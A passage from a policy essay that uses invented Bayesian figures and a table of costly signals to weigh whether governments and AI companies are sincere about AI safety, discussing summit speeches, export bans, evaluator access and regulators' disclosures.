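An observer might start by thinking there is a 50% chance that a government is sincerely worried. A worried government might support AI safety in a summit speech 95% of the time and an unworried one 90% of the time, because the speech requires no sacrifice and makes a good impression. Hearing it should raise the observer's estimate only to 51%. A worried government might let foreign testers examine an unreleased model from its leading laboratory 40% of the time, and an unworried one 5% of the time, so such access should raise the estimate from 50% to 89%. A refusal should lower it only to 39%, since most worried governments would refuse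 too. These figures are also invented, but they show why actions that require sacrifice can be strong evidence when they happen, while their absence is only weak evidence.

| Statement or conduct | Cost | Other likely motives |
|---|---|---|
| Summit speech or declaration | Almost none | Prestige, a seat at the table |
| Appeal for everyone to slow down | Low until the speaker slows down | Keeping a lead, publicity |
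| Safety guidance for a country's own companies | Low if voluntary | Orderly growth, political control |
| Export ban | Lost sales | Keeping technology from rivals |
| Delay to a company's own release, such as Z.ai's with GLM-5.3 | Lost users and time | Publicity, protecting revenue |
| Public admission of a company's own failure | Embarrassment, possible penalties | Getting ahead of a leak |
| Access for independent evaluators | Secrets, some freedom of action | Reassuring customers and investors |

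A government's willingness to make sacrifices is not enough to show what it means by safety, because people can interpret the same sacrifice in opposite ways. After the American order that took Anthropic's models offline in June, ChinaTalk joked in the introduction to its *Emergency Pod* that the administration had "caught the AI safety bug". In their China Daily article *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, Wang and Zhang (2026) said the order echoed Cold War tactics.

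Conduct is most informative when it helps a rival or hurts the actor in a way that the other motives cannot explain. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators partly meets this test, and would meet it more fully if the evaluators could publish their findings without the company's consent. On the Chinese side, the only identifiable case among TC260's examples of misbehaving models is American. A Chinese regulator that reported a serious failure by a leading Chinese model, in enough detail for foreign laboratories to learn from it, would give up both prestige and a technical advantage.
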